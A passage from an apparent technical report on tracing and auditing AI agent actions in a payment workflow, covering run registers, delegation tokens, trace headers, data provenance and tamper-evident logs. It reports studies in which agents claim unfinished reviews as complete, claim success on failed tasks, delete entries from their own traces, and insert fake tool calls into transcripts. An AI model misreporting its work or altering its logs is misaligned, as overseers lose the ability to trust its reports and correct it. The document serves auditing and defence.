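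Short lifetimes make runs harder to investigate. When the supplier complains a week after the payment, payer run 207 has ended and its certificate has expired. The bank's log still contains the name "payer/run-207", but the name is useless unless the company can look it up. If it can't, it has replaced one shared account with thousands of names that nobody can interpret.

The company should therefore keep a register of runs, with entries that remain after the credentials expire. For each run, it should record the configuration and model version, the run that started it, the person it acted for, the owner responsible for it, and when its credential was valid. Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency already requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and give them short-lived tokens. A registry that lists only configured agents wouldn't be enough,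 because the bank is asking about one run. The company should keep the entries for at least as long as its payment records, since a supplier may complain months later.

Names also need to stay unique. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose co-authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, proposes identifiers that the issuer never reassigns. If the company restarted its numbering every Monday, the bank's entry for run 207 could lead an investigator to the following week's run 207 instead.

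In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry, on NIST's behalf, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. The invoice company needs both kinds. The configured payer agent needs a lasting identity so that the company can manage its permissions and assign it an owner. Each run needs a temporary identity, which the register links to the lasting one.

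### The third and fourth hops

Suppose the company rents its payer agent from a payments firm. That agent passes the transfer to another company's currency agent, which instructs the bank. The employee's authority now makes four hops: to the orchestrator, the payer, the currency agent and the bank. Otsuka and colleagues say that at the third or fourth hop, no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove which human authorised which agent to take which action.

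If the currency company's server issued the last token, its signature lets the bank verify that the server recorded a chain leading back to employee 317, but not that the employee or the invoice company agreed to any of it. The bank has only the currency company's word for the earlier names, and it may have no contract with the company they came from.

Permissions are equally hard to check. Each hop should narrow what the next agent may do, so that an agent with permission to pay one invoice can't pass on permission to empty the account. But the invoice company may call its permission "pay-invoice" while the currency company's nearest equivalent is "transfer", and no shared vocabulary exists for deciding whether one is narrower. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, adds that often only the issuer's own policy enforces the narrowing. An outside party can't confirm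 the narrowing from the token, so it has to trust the issuer.

Many hops don't use OAuth. The planners of a new IETF effort on auditing agents invited comments in May 2026, and the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one hop relies on cookies, API keys or home-made session tokens. This can happen inside a single company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and in October 2025 South noted that it didn't yet fully standardise how the server offering a tool should identify itself to the service behind it. If the invoice company's agents send a perfect delegation token to a payment tool, and the tool then contacts the bank with a fixed key, the bank receives only the key. The company would need to store the token with the bank's transaction number to link the two.

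The claim by Otsuka and colleagues still holds for chains that cross company boundaries. In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues made a slightly more cautious claim, that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. But the original claim is too strong for chains inside one company. If a single authorization server issues every token, it can sign a chain with four actors as easily as one with two. The signature proves what the server recorded and isn't independent proof from each participant, but a company investigating its own agents already has to trust its own server.

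Otsuka and colleagues call multi-agent systems "fundamentally unaccountable" until every hop carries cryptographic proof. That confuses attribution with accountability, since the invoice company still owes the supplier its money. If the chain is broken, the company loses the ability to find the run responsible, and perhaps to recover the money from the payments firm or the currency company.

### Decentralised identifiers

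One way to prove a chain across companies is to have each participant sign its own hand-over. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, make this possible without a common authority. An agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys, derives its identifier from the public key, and proves the identifier is its own by signing with the private key. The employee could sign a statement that the orchestrator may pay certain invoices, the orchestrator could sign a narrower one for the payer, and so on. The bank would then check each signature back to the employee without relying on the currency company's word.

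In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues proposed a system of this kind. It combines a DID, a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, and a time-limited delegation that binds the agent's actions to a human. They argue that central registration is a poor fit for agents because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that don't trust each other. The behavioural fingerprint is meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly substitutes another. They prove that the design resists impersonation and enforces time limits, given their assumptions about the cryptography and the surrounding systems.

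The proposal shows that the missing proof is technically possible, but it is a design rather than a deployed protocol, so it doesn't refute the April claim. A signature proves only that someone held a key, so the bank still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to an employee of the invoice company. Otsuka and colleagues observe that DID systems depend in practice on shared registries, trust frameworks and lists of revoked credentials, which someone has to run. Copying also remains a problem, because two runs with the same private key have the same identity.

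For the invoice company's original workflow, DIDs would add complexity for little gain. They make more sense for the rented payer and the currency agent, because no single server has authority over all the parties.

### Where the standards stand

The IETF is still deciding how much of this needs new standards. Its OAuth group spent several meetings in September 2026 examining whether old assumptions hold for software that acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Two unrelated proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has gone to the OpenID Foundation (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

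A third proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth instead of replacing them. In April it was a submission from one group of engineers, and its security section contained only the words "TODO Security". The IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted it as a working draft, but it can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

The work closest to the question of who did what is *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, in which Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happens, but give different organisations no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions at each moment and the resulting actions. The request proposed a common format for audit records, along with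 additions to OAuth and HTTP, the web's basic protocol, that would carry the context from one step to the next. The accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), includes separate records for an action, a delegation and a change in permissions.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request in July, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, so the session was about whether and how to begin the work. A company that deploys agents in 2027 shouldn't wait for the result.

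NIST's work is also at an early stage. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but lists even a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) In the meantime, NIST recommends the parts that already work, including unique agent identities, short-lived credentials and narrowly scoped tokens. Those would be enough for the invoice company to identify its payer run.

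### The people behind the agents

If a token identifies employee 317, the bank and any service in between can see which employee asked for what. This is a modest intrusion for company payments, but a more serious one for people who use agents in their private lives. Flanagan worries that traceable agents would let different services combine what they know about one person. A record of visits to airline websites reveals that somebody may be travelling, but an agent's instructions could also reveal that they have a medical condition, have a spending limit, and are going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

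A service can often identify an agent and check that it has permission without knowing which user gave it. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already allows a server to give each service a different pseudonym for the same person. The bank would see one pseudonym and the currency company another, and only the invoice company could connect either to employee 317. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting an agent show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents.

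Otsuka and colleagues point out that, with either method, each check still leaves a trace of when it happened and which service asked for it, and that enough of these traces together show what an organisation's agents do. They see a direct conflict between investigation, which requires connecting events, and privacy, which requires keeping them separate, and they find that no current framework achieves both. A pseudonym that lasts for years gradually becomes a profile, but if it changes with every request, the bank can't notice that one run has made five strange payments in a row.

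The conflict is easier to manage if only one party can link an agent to a person. Vehicle number plates work roughly this way. Any witness can write one down, but finding the registered keeper generally requires a legitimate reason and access to a register. Agents could likewise carry pseudonyms that their provider links to a person only in response to a lawful request, such as a court order. This suits the invoice company, because it holds the link and the bank already knows which company to ask.

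Having the provider hold the link between an agent and its user is a weaker protection for private users. The provider's record of everything they had delegated would attract thieves, and users in some countries would have good reason to fear what counts as a lawful request for it. The provider can reduce the danger by requiring traceable identities only for consequential actions, such as transferring money but not comparing flight prices. It can also delete old links, but if it does so after 30 days, it can't help a victim who discovers the fraud on day 40.

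## Recording actions and linking them across agents and tools

The company can now look up payer run 207 by name, but the name doesn't show what the run did or who asked for it. To find out, the company needs a record of each action and a way to link records across agents and tools. Ordinary logs rarely provide either. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a typical financial log contains little more than "payment executed".

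### The record of one payment

To answer the questions of execution and authority, a record must contain the run that acted, the run that started it, the principal, the tool, the arguments (the details that the agent gave the tool), the authority the run used, the rules the system checked, the result and the time. For the payment of 48,000 euros, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "payer/run-207",
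  "parent_run": "orchestrator/run-41",
  "principal": "employee-317",
  "tool": "bank-payments/transfer",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Harbour Paper Ltd",
    "account": "4400187731",
    "amount": "48,000.00 EUR",
    "invoice": "2291"
  },
  "authority": {
    "token": "tok-88f1",
    "scope": "pay-invoice",
    "expires": "14:35:00"
  },
  "rules_checked": [
    { "rule": "approval from 50,000 EUR", "outcome": "not needed" },
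    { "rule": "supplier on list", "outcome": "passed" },
    { "rule": "account format valid", "outcome": "passed" }
  ],
  "result": { "status": "accepted", "bank_reference": "B-550219" },
  "time": {
    "requested": "2026-10-06 14:31:07",
    "answered": "2026-10-06 14:31:09"
  }
}
```

The record contains the token's number rather than the token itself, because otherwise anyone who could read the log might use the token before it expired. If the company leaves out a field, at least one of the two questions becomes harder or impossible to answer:

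| Missing field | What the company can no longer tell | Question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Which of the five payer runs sent the money | Execution |
| Parent run | Which orchestrator run handed over the job | Authority |
| Principal | Which employee the runs were working for | Authority |
| Tool | Whether the run sent a transfer or only drafted one | Execution |
| Arguments | Which payment this was, and whether it matched the request | Both |
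| Authority used | Whether the run had its own permission or borrowed another's | Authority |
| Rules checked | Whether the system applied the approval limit or skipped it | Authority |
| Result | Whether the money left or the bank refused | Execution |
| Time | Whether the token was still valid, and which entry in the bank's log matches | Both |

The list of rules also provides a first clue to the cause, since none of the three checks concerns who owns the account. A missing check is easy to overlook, so the company should compare the list with the checks the head of accounts payable requires.

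Kühlewind and Birkholz want actions to be recorded at the point where they take effect, which here is the payment tool. The tool should record the request as it arrived, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, requires two records for every payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk: the decision to allow the payment, recorded beforehand, and the outcome, recorded afterwards. The invoice workflow probably isn't such a system, but the practice suits any payment. If payer run 207 crashes just after sending the transfer, the company still has the first record and knows to ask the bank what happened.

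### From the request to the bank

The company can connect its records with a method engineers already use to follow one web request through dozens of programs. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header, a line of text that one program sends to another with a request. The header contains a trace identifier and a parent identifier. The trace identifier stays the same throughout, while each onward call gets a new parent identifier, according to the documentation for tctx, a software library.

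When employee 317 submits the request, the company's software generates a random trace identifier for the whole task and a separate identifier for this first step. The orchestrator run gives its own step a new identifier and records the employee's request as its parent. When it starts payer run 207, it passes on the trace identifier and its own step's identifier, which becomes the payer's parent. The payer run does the same when it calls the payment tool, and the tool writes what it receives to its own log. Shortened to a few characters, the identifiers look like this:

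| Step | Trace | Own identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from employee 317 | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Orchestrator run 41 | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| Reader run 112 | 7c1e | c3 | b2 |
| Checker run 163 | 7c1e | d4 | b2 |
| Payer run 207 | 7c1e | e5 | b2 |
| Transfer by the payment tool | 7c1e | f6 | e5 |

An investigator can start from the transfer and follow the parents back to the employee in three steps. A search for 7c1e also finds the reader and checker runs, which the payment token omitted. If the bank ignores the header, the payment tool can store the bank's transaction number, as in the record above, or put the trace identifier in the payment's reference field.

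The 2021 standard is still in force, and W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists a second version as a deliverable. The standard connects requests but doesn't cover who made them or with what permission, so Kühlewind and Birkholz propose extending it. Their extra headers would carry the current actor, the party it acts for, the delegation chain and a reference to its current permissions.

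Traces are easier to search when every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines such names and records each operation as a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for running a workflow, invoking an agent and executing a tool. The agent's name, version and identifier each have a field. However, the conventions don't specify whether the agent identifier belongs to a configured agent or to one run, so the company should use the span's identifier, which covers a single invocation.

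These conventions help more with execution than with authority. The agent spans have no field for the principal or the permission used, so the company would have to add both. The spans also omit messages to and from the model by default, because these are likely to contain personal data. Unless the company turns on message recording, a trace might show that the payer run called the payment tool but not the account number.

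The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry also notes that some agent frameworks record an orchestrating agent as a workflow, while others record it as another agent. The company should store the version of the conventions with each trace, or a search in 2027 may miss payments from 2026.

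The Model Context Protocol has a finalized rule for tool calls that puts W3C's identifiers in a metadata field inside each request. But a tool that receives the identifiers doesn't necessarily log them. According to the protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby toolkit passes them through unchanged, and the developer must connect them to the tool's own tracing.

### How links decay

The link can be lost at any hop between agents or tools. If each hop preserves it 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a five-hop chain stays whole about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and a ten-hop chain about 60 percent. To keep 95 percent of five-hop chains whole, each hop would have to preserve the link about 99 percent of the time.

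The 77 percent figure assumes that hops fail independently, which is a simplification. If the same 5 percent of tasks failed at every hop, 95 percent of the chains would survive. If every hop failed on different tasks, 75 percent would, so 77 percent is close to the worst case. In practice, I expect most failures to have a fixed cause, such as a queue that drops the header from every message. The company would then have no links on one route and good links on the others, which is easier to notice and repair than losing a random 5 percent of links at every hop.

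Dash0's *W3C Trace Context Explained* explains that a trace breaks into disconnected segments when one program fails to forward the headers. An investigator at the invoice company would then find the request in one segment and the payment in another. The amount and time may be enough to match a single transfer of 48,000 euros to its request, but they are not enough for forty monthly payments of the same fee.

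Summarised hand-overs lose information even when every header arrives. The payer run reports "three invoices paid" to the orchestrator, which tells the employee that everything is done. Agents need such summaries because full transcripts would overload the orchestrator, but the company must also keep the underlying records. Besanson (2026) calls this loss "attribution dilution" in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they work. Each action still has a known author, but after several hand-overs nobody can see how it relates to the person who started the task. SARC therefore attaches each sub-agent's full records to the point in the trace where the orchestrator started that sub-agent.

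Queues make actions harder to link because the sender and receiver have no direct connection. If a payer run collects a job an hour after the orchestrator left it, the original request has ended, so the queue must store the request's identifiers with the job. Developers have to build this in. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a wrapper to carry tracing information across such gaps, according to its *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*. If one payer run collects ten jobs at once, it has ten parents, and a record with space for only one will omit the other nine.

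A background process may have no incoming request to inherit identifiers from. For example, if a program retries failed payments every night and the company didn't save the original identifiers with each failed payment, the retry starts a new trace, and the payment appears to originate with the program.

Links can also be lost when tools run by other companies use different formats. In a proposal for a protocol between client programs and agents, Cole gives the example of one side using the key "traceparent" and the other "otel.traceparent", which breaks the link even though both sides support tracing. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, describes the same problem when an application's developers and its cloud provider use different tracing tools.

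An outside company may also refuse to record anything, a problem Kühlewind and Birkholz admit their architecture can't solve. The September revision of their draft adds an option for companies willing to keep records. Each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the other agent's store over the connection they already share. This requires more trust in the companies running the agents than an independent store would.

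### Influence without a call

Agents that share a file or a memory can influence each other without any call between them, so there is no header to forward. Suppose reader run 88, working on a different task, copied the forged account number into the supplier file at 09:00, and payer run 207 read the file at 14:31. The payment's trace would omit run 88 but include checker run 163, which finished seconds before the payment and had nothing to do with where the number came from. The invented contact list in the AI Village also spread through a shared file.

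The order of events is weak evidence that one influenced another. If the computers' clocks agree, timestamps can rule out anything that happened after the payment, but hundreds of events came before it. Parent identifiers show which run started another, but not whose information the new run used.

The company can fill this gap by recording the origin of the data. When reader run 88 writes the account number to the supplier file, the software stores a second record with it:

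```json
{
  "field": "supplier account",
  "value": "4400187731",
  "written_by": "reader/run-88",
  "trace": "3b90",
  "source": "invoice-2291.pdf, received by email",
  "verified": false,
  "time": "2026-10-06 09:04:52"
}
```

When the payer run reads the number, the software also records which version of the file the number came from. An investigator can then trace the payment to the file, the file to reader run 88, and that run to the forged invoice. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries and tool outputs this way.

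Such records could also have prevented the loss. Besanson proposes labelling all outside input with its source, and allowing high-stakes actions only when the data behind them comes from a trusted source. An unverified number from an email attachment would fail that test, and the workflow would stop for human review.

Recording reads and data origins adds considerable overhead. Every read needs a record, so a run in which the payer consults thirty documents before one transfer produces thirty-one records instead of one. Every shared file and database also has to keep the origin attached to the data. If one of them discards the origin, the chain breaks, just as it does when a header is dropped.

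It is harder to trace which inputs influenced a model's output. Once a run has read thirty documents, its next output could depend on any of them, and the records list only what the run read. If the company treats an output as untrusted whenever any of its inputs is, almost nothing will count as trusted after a few hand-overs, and people will start approving the warnings by habit.

The invoice company can avoid most of this by tracking only the values that could cause a large loss, above all the account number. If ordinary code copies the number from one place to the next, and the model only refers to it, the record of where it came from stays exact. If a model retypes the number, the company can still compare the digits, but it can't do the same for a judgement such as "this supplier looks reliable".

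### Three designs for the record

The audit architecture, Sharif's logging format and SARC's call-chain record each cover part of what the invoice company needs:

| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif | Besanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent | The agent and its session | The agent that chose the action and the agent that carried it out |
| Principal | Yes, with the delegation chain | No mandatory field | Yes, as the first entry in the call chain |
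| Authority | Scope and expiry, plus a record of each change | A trust level | What every party in the chain was permitted to do |
| Rules checked | Not in the sample record | Optional policy reference and reasons for refusal | Every rule, with its outcome |
| Arguments | Target and operation | Hash only | Tool name only |
| Result | In the tool's own record | Yes | Only the outcomes of the rules |
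| Link | Trace and parent identifiers | Previous record in the session | Position in a tree |

Besanson's record is the strongest on authority. It identifies the agent that chose an action separately from the one that executed it, so it would show whether the orchestrator or the payer run picked the forged invoice for payment. An agent's authority can also only shrink along the chain, because the record contains the permissions that all the parties share. However, the accompanying experiment, a simulated procurement task, measured how well SARC blocked forbidden purchases, not whether anyone could trace a bad outcome afterwards.

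Sharif's format is the most detailed, and a programmer could start implementing it now, but it fits the invoice case worst. It has fields for a person who overrides the agent or decides a matter the agent refers to them, but none for the person who made the request, so employee 317 might not be recorded. Each parallel branch needs a separate session, and the only required link between sessions is in the orchestrator's record of the hand-over. If the company lost that record, the payer run's session might contain no link to the orchestrator.

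The format also prohibits raw inputs and outputs, and stores a hash of the arguments instead. The company couldn't read the account number from the record, but it could use the hash to confirm a suspected number if it could reproduce every other detail exactly. The hash doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because someone who knew all the other details could have a computer try every possible account number until one matched. Sharif allows the raw data to be kept in a separate, access-controlled store linked to the record, and the invoice company would need one.

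Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, first published in May, handles linking best. One trace identifier joins all its records, including those of conversations and approvals. An auditor can use the records of permission changes to work out what the payer run was allowed to do at 14:31, even if someone changed its permissions at 14:40. The draft's field names are still placeholders. I think the invoice company should start from this design, add Besanson's list of rules with their outcomes, and adopt Sharif's practice of writing a record before each payment.

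None of the three is a standard. SARC is a working paper, and the other two are individual submissions that the IETF hasn't adopted. Rival drafts include IETF's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which is meant for regulators to inspect. According to another, submitted to the IETF (2026) in March, existing rules require audit trails without prescribing a format. That probably explains why so many people are proposing one.

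### What to keep

The payment record above takes about a kilobyte, so a million of them would take about a gigabyte. Transcripts and source documents take far more space, but an engineer needs them to find the cause. More detail can also make a log harder to use. According to Greptime, an earlier OpenTelemetry design recorded every message separately, which produced so many entries for long conversations that they were hard to search and connect.

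Engineers who monitor speed often record only a sample of requests. W3C's header includes a flag for this, and a value of 01 means a system is storing the trace, according to http.dev. A sample is enough to find slow programs, but it may omit the payment in a dispute. The company should therefore record every action that changes something outside the workflow, regardless of the flag's value, and sample only harmless steps such as searches.

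Confidentiality is a reason to limit what goes in a log, because a transcript can contain bank details, private messages and the agent's reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash in any log that outsiders can see and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control. This works only as long as the content survives. If the company deletes the forged invoice and keeps only the hash, it can still check a copy that somebody else produces, but it can't recover what the reader run received from the hash alone.

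When a trace crosses into another company, its identifiers can reveal roughly how large the workflow is, how it is organised and which agents took part, even without any content. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that people already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts and gather information for attacks. They propose replacing the delegation chain at the company's boundary with a code that only the originating company can translate.

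Companies don't need to keep records and transcripts for the same length of time. Sharif recommends keeping audit records for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others, though the law may require longer. If someone has a right to have their data erased, the format replaces the record with a marker that keeps the record's identifier, time and place in the sequence. An investigator can then see that an action took place and that the company deliberately deleted the details.

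If the invoice company can't keep everything, its first priority should be to keep the action records, the links between them and the register of runs for as long as it keeps its payment records. The invoices and the agents' instructions are the next priority. Instructions that many runs share take little space, but any that the orchestrator writes during a run need separate copies. The company can delete full transcripts sooner, perhaps after a few months, unless somebody has complained or the run ended in an error.

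Nobody knows at the time which transcripts will matter. A reader run that copies a number looks harmless until another run sends money to that number. The company should therefore wait until a task has finished before deciding what to delete. If the task includes a payment, the company should keep the transcripts of every run in its trace and every run that supplied its data. This policy relies on the same links that an investigation does. If the link to reader run 88 is missing, the company will treat that run's transcript as routine and may delete it before the supplier complains.

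## Missing and falsified records, and how to test for them

A program may fail to write a log entry, write it under the wrong actor, lose it in a crash or delete it on schedule, and the remaining entries can be false. To find most of these failures, the invoice company has to compare its log with a record that somebody else kept, because a log with a missing entry usually looks complete.

### How records fail

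The best-documented missing entries come from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot summarises a file for an employee, the customer's audit log should show that it opened the file. On 4 July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that the log sometimes omitted this, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The researcher came across the gap when it happened by accident, but a user could also cause it deliberately. The chief technology officer of another security company, Zenity, had reported the same fault a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and promised a full fix for 17 August, but said it had no plans to tell customers.

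Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit records listed the files Copilot had read. But the fix can't restore entries that Copilot never wrote. If a document leaked in June 2025, a customer can't rule anyone out just because the log doesn't mention the document.

Other systems leave gaps by design. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that several published designs let logging "fail open", meaning the agent keeps working when the log is unavailable. Entries go missing mainly when the system is under stress, which is when an investigator is most likely to need them.

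An entry that names the wrong actor is harder to spot than a missing entry because it leaves no gap in the log. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) cites a survey, paid for by the security vendor Aembit, in which 43 percent of organisations said their agents used shared service accounts and 31 percent said agents sometimes ran under a person's identity. Surapani and colleagues consider a call more dangerous when it has a valid credential but no trail to a person than when it has no credential, because the call with the valid credential passes every check and looks legitimate.

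Records can also disappear after a program has produced them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran agents' recorded sessions through ordinary monitoring software and shut down the relays, the programs that collect log entries and pass them on, for 15 to 45 seconds. With default settings, senders dropped some batches of entries, and a restarted relay skipped the lines written while it was down. Even without a crash, records can be lost when several programs write to the same log at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two such programs lost 9.66 percent of the records, and eight lost 31.32 percent, without any warning. Five payer runs that share one log file could lose records in the same way.

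Some records are missing because they have expired. Microsoft keeps audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go plan, so a customer that discovers a fraud eight months after it happened will no longer have the logs unless it made its own copy.

Finally, an entry can be false. This can happen by accident, as when a system records that it allowed a payment but crashes before passing the permission on. It can also be deliberate. For example, some of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face put fake tool calls in their own transcripts.

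### What agents report about their own work

Suppose the payer run reports, "Three invoices paid, all accounts verified." A week later, that report may be the only record of the checks that anyone can find.

Recent experiments give good reason to distrust an agent's own report of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security faults, and compared each final report with the tool calls in the transcript. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap.

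Runs that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while runs that had opened every file missed 32 percent.

Delegating to sub-agents didn't solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, but when they still fell short, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The study's tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to every workflow; an agent paying one invoice has less to skip than one reading a whole repository. Anthropic also acknowledges that its Opus 5 model may pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them, so a sub-agent's false report can end up in the main agent's report.

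*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that agents claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose results can be checked in a database. This figure covers only agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. On another benchmark, the rate of false success was 3 percent where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44 to 52 percent elsewhere. The tasks differed in other ways too, so verification may not explain the whole difference. Asking another model to judge is a poor substitute for independent verification, because the judge models treated confident wording as evidence that the work was done.

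Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, whether or not the agent did the work. They didn't test this, though OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

An agent may also finish a task but misdescribe what it observed or what a file contains, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. For example, the payer run may really have paid three invoices, but without verifying any account.

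An agent may have acted even if its chat log shows no actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, warns that tool calls and file edits can take place outside the chat log. A company should treat an agent's report as a lead to check. The tool calls in the transcript are better evidence, as long as the agent can't edit the transcript.

### A second writer

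Even the transcript usually comes from a single source, the harness, which is the software that runs an agent and carries its tool calls. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Readers of these records could name the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records.

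*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that one writer's records aren't enough to rule out missing entries. Suppose the invoice company claims that a person approved every payment of 50,000 euros or more, and the agents' log shows two such payments, both with approvals. The log would look the same if it omitted a third payment that nobody approved, so nobody can confirm the claim from the log alone. The bank's statement can reveal a third payment because the agents don't write it.

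Disproving the claim that every payment was approved takes much less evidence than confirming it. One payment on the bank's statement with no match in a complete approval log disproves it, while confirming it requires a record that would show every payment. If the company has lost the approval log for the hour of that payment, the approval may have existed, so under Zhao's approach the auditor would call the payment undecidable and name the missing record.

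The payment tool is a good source for a second log, since every payment passes through it. The company should keep this log in storage that no agent's credentials can reach, and the tool should be able to add entries but not change them. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and sometimes without being asked when it raised their reward. A different team should administer the storage, because the people who built the payer agent also have a reason to want a clean log.

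If the tool can't store the log entry it writes before a payment, it should refuse to send the money. This means payments stop whenever the log is unavailable. An hour's delay does little harm for overdue invoices, but a hospital would need to weigh the risk of delay more carefully.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry stores a hash that the software calculates from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256 and include every field. A version simple enough to check by hand multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses zero as the previous hash.

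| Entry | Payment | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 euros by run 205 | 0 + 1,250 = 1,250 | 253 |
| 2 | 48,000 euros by run 207 | 31 × 253 + 48,000 = 55,843 | 11 |
| 3 | 3,100 euros by run 208 | 31 × 11 + 3,100 = 3,441 | 450 |

Suppose somebody later changes the second amount to 4,800 euros. The sum becomes 12,643 and the hash should be 679, but the log still contains 11, so the change is obvious. Deleting the entry would also be obvious, because the third payment's hash should then be 973, but the log contains 450.

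A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change. The new hashes would be 253, 679 and 221, and the altered chain would pass every check. To guard against this, the company should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 450 that evening, a log that ends in 221 is not the same log. The outside copy also shows whether somebody has cut entries off the end, which the chain's own checks would miss because the shortened chain is still valid.

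The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could change 48,000 to 48,997 without changing the hash. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, far too many for anyone to find a match by trial and error.

But no hash function can reveal that an entry was never made or was false from the start. If the payment tool never records the 48,000-euro payment, the log contains two payments with hashes 253 and 973, and the chain is valid. If the tool records 4,800 euros while the bank sends 48,000, the hashes are again 253, 679 and 221, and this time they match the auditor's copy.

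Zhao reports that *Hearsay* tested 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a separate log outside the harness caught all 28.

### Scoring a system's records

*Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, offers a way to measure records instead of merely calling them good or bad. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions:

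| Dimension | What an auditor needs to know | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The payment and its account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | Whether the payer run had tried before and been refused |
| Policy checkability | Whether anyone can decide if the action followed the rules | The amount, and any approval it needed |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain behind the action | The payer run, the orchestrator run and the employee |
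| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Protection against later changes |

Integrity has four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record gives the whole chain, from the run that acted back to the person it acted for. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover, counting from the run that acted and stopping at the first gap. A payment whose record names the employee but not the payer run therefore has a depth of zero. Despite the dimension's name, both measures cover execution and authority and don't determine who must answer to the supplier.

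Depth is hard to interpret without the chain length, because longer chains score higher even if the records are no better. An average depth of 2.5 is good if most chains have three links and poor if most have six.

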